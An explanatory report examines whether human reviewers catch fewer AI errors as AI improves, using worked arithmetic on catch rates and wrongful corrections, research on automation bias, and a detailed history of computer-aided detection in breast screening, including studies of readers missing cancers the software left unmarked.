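# Does human review of AI outputs get worse as the AI gets better?

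## What would it mean for human review to get worse?

In human review, a person checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output and corrects any errors before anyone relies on it. For example, a radiologist reads an X-ray alongside software that marks suspicious spots, or an editor compares a machine-written summary with its sources. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, describes human review as the most often proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a recent amendment delayed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

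*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how human review has grown harder as AI systems have changed. Overseers of older systems mostly checked a single output, such as a risk score. With chatbots, they have to judge long passages of text or code that often have no single correct answer. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, users get repeated requests for approval while intermediate results pile up faster than anyone can read them.

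As AI systems improve, their mistakes become rarer, and a common worry is that reviewers then get worse at finding the ones that remain. "Worse" can mean several things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Three different claims

One claim is that reviewers detect and correct a smaller share of the AI's errors. This share is the catch rate. It falls if a reviewer used to catch eight errors in ten and now catches four, even if the finished work has improved.

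Another meaning is that the reviewed output gets worse. The relevant measure is the number of remaining errors, which are all the errors in the final output, whether the reviewer missed them or introduced them. The people who use the output mostly care about this number.

The most damaging claim is that human review makes the AI's output worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which proposes a working definition of human oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. They also distinguish error detection, where a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them, from the more demanding goal of synergy, where the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

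### An example with 10,000 outputs

In this invented example, one person reviews 10,000 AI outputs, each either right or wrong. As the AI improves, the share of outputs it gets wrong falls from 5% to 3% to 1%, while the share of those errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 60% to 40%.

The reviewer misses 100 errors when the AI's error rate is 5%, 120 when it is 3%, and 60 when it is 1%. The catch rate falls at both steps, but the number of missed errors rises and then falls. It rises when the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. From 5% to 3%, the AI's errors fall by two fifths while the share the reviewer misses doubles, so more errors get through. From 3% to 1%, the errors fall by two thirds while the share missed rises by only half, so fewer get through.

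Reviewers also "correct" things that were right. Suppose this one wrongly overturns 2% of the AI's correct outputs:

| AI error rate | Errors with no review | Catch rate | Errors missed | New errors from the reviewer | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 80% | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 3% | 300 | 60% | 120 | 194 | 314 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 60 | 198 | 258 |

Review removes a net 210 errors from the weakest AI's output, but adds a net 14 to the middle AI's and 158 to the best AI's. The best AI's output still has the fewest errors after review, so someone who looked only at the remaining errors would see an improvement and might never notice that review had become harmful.

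Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer fixes more outputs than they spoil. If the AI's error rate is *q*, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs, that condition is *cq* > *f*(1 − *q*). With *f* at 2% and an error rate of 5%, the reviewer has to fix 38% of the errors to break even. At an error rate of 3%, they have to fix about 65%. At 1%, they can't break even, because a reviewer who fixed all 100 errors in 10,000 outputs would also introduce 198 new ones. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil, so review can start to add more errors than it removes even if the reviewer's attention never flags.

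The sum counts a missed error and a spoiled output as equally harmful, but often they aren't. With the best AI, the reviewer fixes 40 errors and creates 198, so review still does more good than harm if a missed error is at least five times as harmful as a wrongful correction. A missed cancer could well be that much worse than an unneeded follow-up test. But changing a correct figure in a report to a wrong one probably does as much damage as leaving a wrong figure in.

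Testing these claims therefore requires at least two measurements. Researchers commonly record how often people ignore wrong AI advice and how often they follow correct advice, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes in a review of such experiments. But someone who would have reached the same answer alone still counts as having followed the AI. To avoid this, some experimenters ask for a first answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch.

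### When a falling catch rate does no harm

A sensible reviewer arguably *should* catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, because checking takes time and there is less to find. Lijo (2026) gives a simple model of this in *Counting the Bandages*. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. An error that the reviewer misses takes *C* minutes to deal with later, and one that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair. Each further minute of checking is expected to save less time than the one before, and the reviewer stops when the next minute is expected to save less than a minute.

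A checker who knows the AI's true error rate *q* reaches that point after κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, where *q*† = κ/(*C* − *R*). The chance of missing an error is then *q*†/*q*, so the share of drafts that go out with an error is *q* × *q*†/*q* = *q*†, whatever the AI's error rate.

Lijo's illustration uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to clean up after a missed one, which puts *q*† at about 0.85%. On the 10,000 outputs above, this checker would catch 83% of the errors from the 5% AI, 72% from the 3% AI and only 15% from the 1% AI, so about 85 errors would get through in each case. The checker would spend roughly nine minutes on each draft from the weakest AI and less than one on each from the best. Once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, the checker stops checking altogether, and from then on the final output improves as the AI does.

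So a falling catch rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. But this depends heavily on the checker knowing the true error rate. Someone who thinks the AI with a 5% error rate has a 0.5% error rate would decide that checking is not worth the time and let all 500 errors through. The model also leaves out wrongful corrections, so it can't show whether reviewers make good output worse. It is best used as a standard to compare real reviewers with, since few of them know an AI's error rate or work out the value of another minute of checking.

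Rates can also mislead when the amount of work changes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is more reliable, but the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Do people make a good AI's output worse?

Experiments have found such a loss. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone. When the AI was better than people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI on average. When people were better,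 it did 0.46 better than people alone.

Two of the tasks show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. With the AI's help, people reached 69%, which was much better than they did alone but still worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it.

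This fits the arithmetic of the 10,000 outputs, but it doesn't settle the question. The comparison is mostly between experiments with different people and tasks, and doesn't follow one group of reviewers as their AI improves. The results also varied enormously from study to study. Most participants were using AI advice to make a decision, which is a little different from checking finished work, and the AI systems date from before mid-2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, also questions their design, because most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Where participants did find out whether their answers had been right, the human–AI combinations seemed to do somewhat better, though the paper calls that result tentative.

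### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output. Mosier and colleagues coined the term in the 1990s when they studied pilots in a simulated cockpit, according to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). Psychologists call following wrong advice an error of commission, as when a doctor changes a correct prescription because of a false warning. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous dose because the software gave no warning.

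*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when they were correct and raised them by 86.6% when they were incorrect. When the software failed to warn of an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software. The net benefit of such a tool depends on how often it is wrong, which is one reason a more accurate tool can be worth having even if its users rely on it too much.

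*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that it persists with newer AI tools. They cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which is the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

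Automation bias would lower the catch rate. It cannot explain why reviewers overturn correct outputs on their own judgment, which comes from trusting the machine too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both faults. A procedure that makes reviewers more suspicious may help them catch more errors but also lead them to overturn more correct outputs.

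### What breast screening can test

Breast screening has the longest record of people working with detection software. Women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and a reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to call each woman back for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to judge, has been in use since 1998. Large American studies of CAD found that it had no benefit or led to more false alarms.

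The field has its own measures, which are easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that 90 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that a reader finds something suspicious in 81 of those 90 and in 496 of the other 9,910. Then:

- Prevalence, or how common the thing searched for is among the cases reviewed, is 0.9%.
- Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the reader judges suspicious, is 90%.
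- Specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the reader judges normal, is 95%.
- The recall rate, the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back, is 5.8% (577 women).
- The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be right, is 14% (81 of 577).

The reader in this example is right about the great majority of women, but six out of seven recalls are false alarms because few of the women are sick. A small error rate among thousands of healthy women produces more recalls than a high success rate among 90 sick ones.

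Cancer is about this common in real screening. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000. When cancers are this rare, small studies are of little use for detecting a change in sensitivity. Among 10,000 women, a rise from 80% to 84% would mean finding three or four more cancers, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

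Errors in screening are also easier to check than errors in AI-written reports. If a woman has cancer, a biopsy or a later diagnosis will usually reveal it, whereas a wrong sentence in a report may never be discovered. Even so, the number of cancers that screening misses depends on what counts as a miss. An interval cancer is one that was not detected at screening and was diagnosed before the next round. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, government guidance from 2020, screening finds 8 cancers among every 1,000 women, and about 3 of the others develop an interval cancer within three years. But 80% of interval cancers left no sign on the earlier mammogram. If all interval cancers count as misses, sensitivity is roughly 73%; if only those visible in hindsight count, it is about 93%. Comparing two ways of reading mammograms is safer than relying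 on any single figure, provided both use the same rule for counting misses.

Reading scans with CAD is only partly like checking AI output. A radiologist using CAD judges the image, not the machine's answer, has all the evidence on the screen, and could do the whole job without the software. To find an error in an AI's legal analysis or a long piece of code, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues, and if they work it out every time, the AI saves little labour. The argument is weaker where errors are easy to verify, such as a misquoted figure with its source attached.

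The rarity of cancer is also separate from the rarity of AI errors. Cancer stays at around nine in a thousand however good the software is, while a better program makes fewer mistakes. A poor program might wrongly mark harmless spots on thousands of healthy women's mammograms, even though cancer is rare. Screening can therefore show how people search for rare things, including the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is weaker evidence of how the same reader's performance changes as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

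A reader's sensitivity also differs from a catch rate. If radiologists using software find 84% of cancers, that figure combines cases where the software marked the tumour with cases where it marked nothing and the radiologist found the tumour anyway. Only the second group shows whether people catch the software's misses, and to count those cases, researchers need to know what the software marked on each mammogram.

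## Did computer-aided detection improve the reading of mammograms?

Radiologists sometimes overlook a cancer that is visible on the mammogram, and the makers of computer-aided detection (CAD) designed it to point out such cancers. The first program on the American market was the M1000 ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 1998. The machine scanned the X-ray film with a laser, searched the digital signal for possible signs of cancer, and displayed the mammogram on a monitor with markers over the suspicious areas (FDA, 1998). According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, programs of this generation relied on image features that engineers had designed by hand.

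The radiologist had to read the films in the usual way first, then switch on the marks and recheck the marked areas for anything missed. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record also describes the marks as an aid after the initial reading. In theory, a radiologist who follows this order can find more cancers but not fewer, because a mark may prompt a recall but the lack of one is no reason to cancel a recall.

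The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers found at screening, radiologists missed another 20. About half of the missed cancers had visible signs that the reader overlooked, and the other half looked benign. In the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, CAD raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. If that were right, CAD would catch about eight of every ten overlooked cancers. R2 later claimed a larger gain of up to 20,500 additional early detections for every 100,000 cancers that screening finds (AuntMinnie, *R2 Technology installs 200th mammography CAD system*).

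Much of the early evidence came from test sets, which are collections of old mammograms with far more cancers than a clinic would see. This mix can mislead, because it understates how many false alarms a clinic would have for each cancer found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, the share of cancers they flagged rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they flagged rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. That is about two more false alarms for each extra cancer, in a test set where a quarter of the women had cancer. In American screening, about 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and at that rate the same two changes would produce about 140 more false alarms for each extra cancer.

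### How CAD spread

Few clinics used CAD until Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for it. AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* reported that Congress passed a law at the end of 2000 that added $15 to the fee for a mammogram if software analysed it for possible problem areas. The payments started in April 2001, according to *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare.

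Among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, the use of CAD in screening rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. Health Imaging's *AIM*, a news report on the research behind those figures, lists several likely reasons. Manufacturers had lobbied for Medicare payment for CAD, members of Congress did not want to seem to deny women an advance in breast screening, and Congress had closed its own office for assessing technology in 1995. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, or 4.3 million a year (*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, 2010).

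The statistician Donald Berry suggested other reasons for CAD's popularity (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*): manufacturers had built it into digital mammography equipment, its marks reassured the doctor reading the mammogram, and relying on them might help the doctor's defence in a malpractice suit. Clinics had reasons to use CAD whether or not it found more cancers, so its spread is poor evidence that it worked.

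### Three studies of everyday screening

Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during those years. Fenton's group compared their results before and after adoption, and with those of the 36 clinics that never adopted CAD.

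*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported that specificity at the seven clinics fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with CAD and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. The positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, so a larger share of recalls were false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women these clinics screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise amounts to five or six women and chance could easily explain it. Fenton's group estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

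The mix of cancers that radiologists found also seemed to change. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early form in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct, and some cases never become dangerous. DCIS made up 28.1% of the cancers found before CAD and 37.4% afterwards. One likely reason is that CAD tended to mark calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS.

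*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), a larger study by Fenton's group, examined more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 from 684,956 women at 90 clinics in seven states. Twenty-five of the clinics adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity at these clinics fell from 91.9% to 91.4% after they adopted it, according to NEJM Clinician. That is 50 more false alarms per 10,000 women without breast cancer, compared with 300 more in the earlier study. Sensitivity did not clearly change, even though the study included 1,013 women with cancer whose mammograms were read with CAD.

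By the time of the third study, most clinics had replaced film with digital images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

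Lehman and colleagues also looked separately at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, usually because they worked at more than one clinic. These radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. This is the most worrying result in the three studies because it suggests CAD made the same radiologists miss more cancers.

The table gives the recall rates and the number of cancers found. The 2007 and 2011 rows compare clinics before and after they adopted CAD, and the 2015 row compares mammograms read with and without it.

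| Study | Mammograms | Women with cancer in the CAD group | Recall rate without CAD | Recall rate with CAD | Cancers found per 1,000 without CAD | Cancers found per 1,000 with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 429,345 | 156 | 10.1% | 13.2% | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| 2011 | 1.6 million | 1,013 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2015 | 625,625 | 2,520 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the 2011 study, Fenton's group found that CAD had no clear effect on sensitivity after adjusting for differences such as the women's ages and how recently they had last had a mammogram. The fall from 3.6 to 3.2 is in the raw figures, which do not account for these differences.

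### The dispute over the results

The 2007 study drew immediate criticism, much of which Ridley collected. Stamatia Destounis, of a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, objected that the radiologists who used CAD were less experienced than the others, screened women at lower risk, and were still learning to use the software. The first two points affect the comparison between different clinics, but matter much less when comparing the same seven clinics before and after they adopted CAD, because their patients and staff hardly changed.

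The objection that radiologists were still learning to use CAD is harder to dismiss. Fenton replied that the clinics had used CAD for 18 months on average, that leaving out the first three months made little difference, and that the effect showed no sign of fading. But the 38 radiologists at these clinics had read an average of only 821 mammograms each with CAD. The 2015 study is better evidence because Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. They still found no benefit.

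Other critics argued that Fenton's group had measured the wrong thing. The radiologists Tommy Cupples and Stephen Feig both raised objections. Cupples said that a study had to consider the size and stage of the cancers to judge CAD's value, and Feig pointed to the extra DCIS as a sign that CAD was catching cancer earlier. Fenton replied that many DCIS tumours might grow so slowly that they would never trouble the woman, or that ordinary screening would find them later while they were still small. If CAD caught dangerous cancers earlier, though, the invasive cancers that radiologists found with it should have been smaller or less advanced. In the 2011 study, the average invasive tumour measured 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after, and the share at stage 1, the earliest invasive stage, was 60% before and 58% after.

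CAD's defenders also had studies to cite. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported finding almost 20% more cancers with CAD among 12,860 women they had screened over a year, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008). In a study of this kind, the radiologist records a judgment without CAD, then looks at the marks and records a second one. Both judgments concern the same women, which removes a serious problem with the larger studies. However, the first judgment may not be what the radiologist would have decided in a clinic without CAD. A radiologist who knows that the marks are coming might search less carefully, and the measured benefit would then include cancers that the radiologist would otherwise have seen. The gain was also small in absolute terms, since at about four cancers per 1,000 women, 20% more is roughly ten cancers.

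Matthew Gromet's 2008 study was much larger. His practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. The same nine radiologists did the first readings before the switch and the single readings after it, and they had far more experience with CAD than those in Fenton's first study. Their sensitivity was 81.4% as first readers and 90.4% with CAD, while their recall rate rose only from 10.2% to 10.6%.

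Sensitivity rose from 81.4% to 90.4% with CAD, but the number of cancers that the radiologists found rose by only 2%, from 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000 women. If the women were otherwise alike, the number found should have risen by about 11%. The rest of the improvement in sensitivity comes from a smaller total number of cancers, which works out to roughly 5.1 per 1,000 women in the earlier period and 4.6 in the later one. That gap could be due to chance, or to differences in the women or in how completely the practice learned of later diagnoses. Whatever the cause, Gromet's study is much weaker evidence for CAD than its sensitivity figures suggest.

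Pooling the studies did not end the disagreement. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies found that CAD significantly increased recalls but did not significantly increase the number of cancers found, according to Lehman and colleagues. Health Imaging reported pooled estimates from Karla Kerlikowske, a physician who was sceptical of CAD. Among 100,000 women, CAD would lead to 50 more cancer diagnoses, 1,190 more false positives and 80 biopsies of healthy women, or about 24 false alarms for each extra cancer. In the 2007 study, there were 156 false alarms and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer.

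None of the three large studies showed that CAD finds extra cancers, so both ratios of false alarms to extra cancers rest on an unproven assumption. If CAD does find them, many women would probably accept 24 false alarms to find one more cancer, but far fewer would accept 156.

None of the three large studies assigned women or clinics to CAD at random, so their results may reflect other changes made when a clinic bought the software, or clinics using it more for difficult mammograms. The studies also drew on the same network of American registries, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, and covered overlapping years, so they are not fully independent. A large British trial was randomised, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it could not show what CAD adds to a single reader.

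The result for the 107 radiologists rests on a small number of cancers. They read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average rate, about 225 of those would have belonged to women with cancer, so a gap of 6.3 percentage points is about 14 cancers. The difference is only just statistically significant, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup analysis. One possible cause they mention is that readers overlook cancers more often when the software leaves them unmarked. Another of their analyses, of 135 radiologists, also found lower accuracy with CAD. Overall, the studies are fairly good evidence that CAD brought no large benefit in everyday use, but much weaker evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers.

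### Thousands of false marks for one more cancer

A calculation by Lehman and colleagues makes it less surprising that software that can find overlooked cancers failed to help. Radiologists without CAD find four or five cancers per 1,000 women. On the most optimistic view, CAD improves sensitivity by 20%, which would add about one more. In the same 1,000 women, CAD would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist has to dismiss almost all of them and still act on the one mark that points to a missed cancer.

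Even if the radiologist acted on only one false mark in 100, and each led to the recall of a different woman, there would be 20 to 40 false alarms for each extra cancer found. To keep the false alarms to ten, the radiologist would have to dismiss between 99.5% and 99.75% of the false marks.

The radiologists in the 2007 study came close to that standard. They recalled 31 more women in every 1,000 when using CAD. If all the extra recalls came from false marks, and CAD made 2,000 to 4,000 false marks per 1,000 women, the radiologists acted on between one in 65 and one in 130 of them. So they dismissed at least 98% of the false marks, and recalls still rose by nearly a third. In the 2011 study, recalls rose by only five women per 1,000, which on the same assumptions means acting on one false mark in 400 to 800.

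Finding one more cancer would easily justify five more recalls. But the results showed no increase in cancers found, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation.

One reason may be that radiologists dismissed correct marks along with the false ones. In the test of 19 radiologists, CAD marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, giving them 304 correct marks to act on in total. They flagged a cancer only 248 times, including any that they found without a mark, so they must have passed over at least 56 of the correct marks, or nearly one in five. The software had also marked something on 73 of the 89 healthy women's mammograms, so a mark was weak evidence that a woman had cancer. Radiologists still had to judge each spot for themselves, and some of the cancers that CAD marked probably looked harmless even on a second look.

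A later test with digital mammograms found hardly any effect. Groups of 14 and 15 radiologists read sets of 300 cases, half of them cancers, with and without CAD. Their accuracy score was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it, according to Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD*. The score is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some radiologists benefited, but the researchers concluded that CAD's marks did not influence readers overall, as Lehman and colleagues recount.

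How clinics used CAD may also have mattered. Fenton suggested to Yee in 2011 that doctors in daily practice might not follow the intended procedure as strictly as those in a trial. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study, told Ridley that radiologists should finish their own evaluation before looking at the marks, and should never drop a suspicion because CAD had not marked it. If some radiologists did drop suspicions for that reason, CAD could lead them to miss some cancers as well as help them find others, and the two effects might roughly cancel out. The large studies can't show whether this happened, because they did not record what radiologists thought before they saw the marks.

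None of this did much to reduce the use of CAD. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that Lehman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year, and that Fenton argued in an editorial on their study that Medicare should stop covering it. In 2016 about 92% of American clinics with digital mammography still used CAD, roughly the same share as in 2008, according to HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening*.

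### Why CAD is a poor test of better AI

CAD's record is a good reason to doubt that an aid will help experts just because it can detect things they miss. If it also raises thousands of false alarms, the experts still have to do most of the difficult judging, and they may dismiss the useful alarms along with the false ones. A laboratory test of the software alone will not reveal these problems.

CAD's record does not prove that people review AI badly. Its marks were nearly always wrong, so radiologists had constant practice in overruling it, and they accepted some false alarms because there were so many. The usual worry about better AI concerns the opposite situation, where reviewers stop looking for errors because the machine is nearly always right.

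These studies also compare reading with CAD to reading without it, whereas testing whether human review gets worse as AI improves would require comparing a worse program with a better one. The closest evidence here is the change from one study to the next. The increase in recalls with CAD fell from 3.1 percentage points in the 2007 study to 0.5 in the 2011 study, and there was no increase in the 2015 study. The difference in sensitivity went from a gain of 3.6 points to no clear change, then to a loss of 2 points. That pattern could fit the idea that reviewers relax as software improves, but it may be noise, since none of the three overall differences in sensitivity was statistically significant. Clinics also moved from film to digital images during those years, and radiologists gained experience with CAD, so the software was not the only thing that changed.

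Finally, the three studies did not record what the software had marked on each mammogram, so they contain no catch rate. In a better test, similar readers would see the same mammograms with different marks.

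## What do readers do when the computer is wrong?

Detection software can mark something harmless (a wrong alarm) or fail to mark a real cancer (wrong silence). A reader who goes along with the software recalls a healthy woman in the first case and sends a woman with cancer home in the second. The large American studies of CAD can't separate these cases because they did not record the marks, but several much smaller experiments can.

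### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, discovered almost by accident how readers are affected when CAD fails to mark a cancer. They wanted to estimate how often readers go wrong in such cases, but an earlier British trial of the ImageChecker contained too few of them. So they assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The software had missed 20 of these cancers. In 11 of those 20 cases it had marked only the wrong places, and in nine it had marked nothing.

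Twenty readers judged all 60 cases with the software's marks visible. They had all taken part in the earlier trial, where CAD missed only about three cancers in ten, and nobody told them it would do worse this time. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% for readers using CAD in the earlier trial.

The marks might have misled them, or the cancers might simply have been hard to see. To find out, Alberdi's group showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer. Six senior readers then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, the researchers set aside six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. The results for the other 24 were as follows:

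| What the software had marked | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only other places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All 24 cancers | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The gap is widest where the software marked nothing, as expected if readers took the absence of marks as a sign of health. But the drop from 54% to 33% rests on only five cancers. The readers with CAD also did nine points worse on the cancers that the software marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. That difference could be due to chance, but these readers also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If this reluctance accounts for nine points in every row, the software's failure to mark cancers explains about 12 of the 21 points in the third row.

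Random assignment would have largely removed this problem, but the researchers couldn't use it because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. But the readers with CAD don't seem to have been less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without CAD.

Some of the readers did not notice how badly the software performed. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

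In a study by Stephen Taplin's group, the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without CAD, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. According to the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, the radiologists using CAD were better at finding visible cancers that the software had marked and worse at finding those it had not. That fits the cause Lehman's group suggested for its result with 107 radiologists.

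### Did they stop looking, or see the cancer and dismiss it?

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may search a mammogram less thoroughly when it has no marks. Or they may find the suspicious spot, be unsure about it, and take the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it, in which case they are using CAD for diagnosis as well as detection. More careful searching would help only with the first problem.

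Both habits are understandable. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software left one or two cancers and six to 11 normal cases unmarked, so an unmarked mammogram was usually normal. The readers were relying on a rule that had worked before but no longer worked in the new set, where nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

The handbook chapter adds a third possibility. A reader who knows the marks are coming may be slower to call a doubtful spot suspicious on the first look, and wait to see whether the software marks it. If no mark appears, the woman isn't recalled. This reader has followed the manufacturer's instructions, since they never dropped a suspicion because of CAD, but they would have recalled the woman without the software. A rule about the order of the steps can't easily prevent this.

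Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used paper reports from the earlier trial to study how the software's marks affected individual judgments. In that trial, 50 readers had judged every case both with and without CAD. The 5,839 reports on 59 cancer cases showed which spots each reader had noted and how suspicious the reader thought they were. Readers using CAD were more likely to examine a cancer, and more likely to call it malignant, than without it if the software had marked the cancer, but less likely to do either if it had not.

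Readers rated some spots as more suspicious with CAD even though they had also noted those spots without it. The marks must therefore have changed their opinion of the spots as well as where they looked, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. In the reports, 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong spot, with or without CAD, so recall figures somewhat overstate how often readers found the cancer.

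*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking to study how ten readers from the English screening programme searched 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a modern commercial AI program. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found ten of these (71%) without AI and only five to six (39%) with it.

The readers also looked around slightly less with AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their gaze settled on a new point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib's team as interpreting this as reduced search effort that led to undetected lesions. Over a 30-second reading, the difference is about one glance. That could matter if the missing glance would have landed on the cancer, but it seems too small to explain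 why these readers missed nearly half the cancers they could find alone. The figures fit at least as well with readers having seen the spot and dismissed it.

A weakness of the study is that the reading with AI always came second. The set also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly flagged, and the share of them that readers correctly did not recall rose from 21% to 39%. Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both kinds of case, and a general reluctance to recall in the second round would produce the same result. However, their gaze changed only in the cases that the AI got wrong, which counts against that explanation.

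Oddly, wrong alarms made readers less likely to recall healthy women. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The AI put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. A low score may reassure a reader much as no mark would. If so, the study did not really test what readers do when the AI wrongly marks something as highly suspicious.

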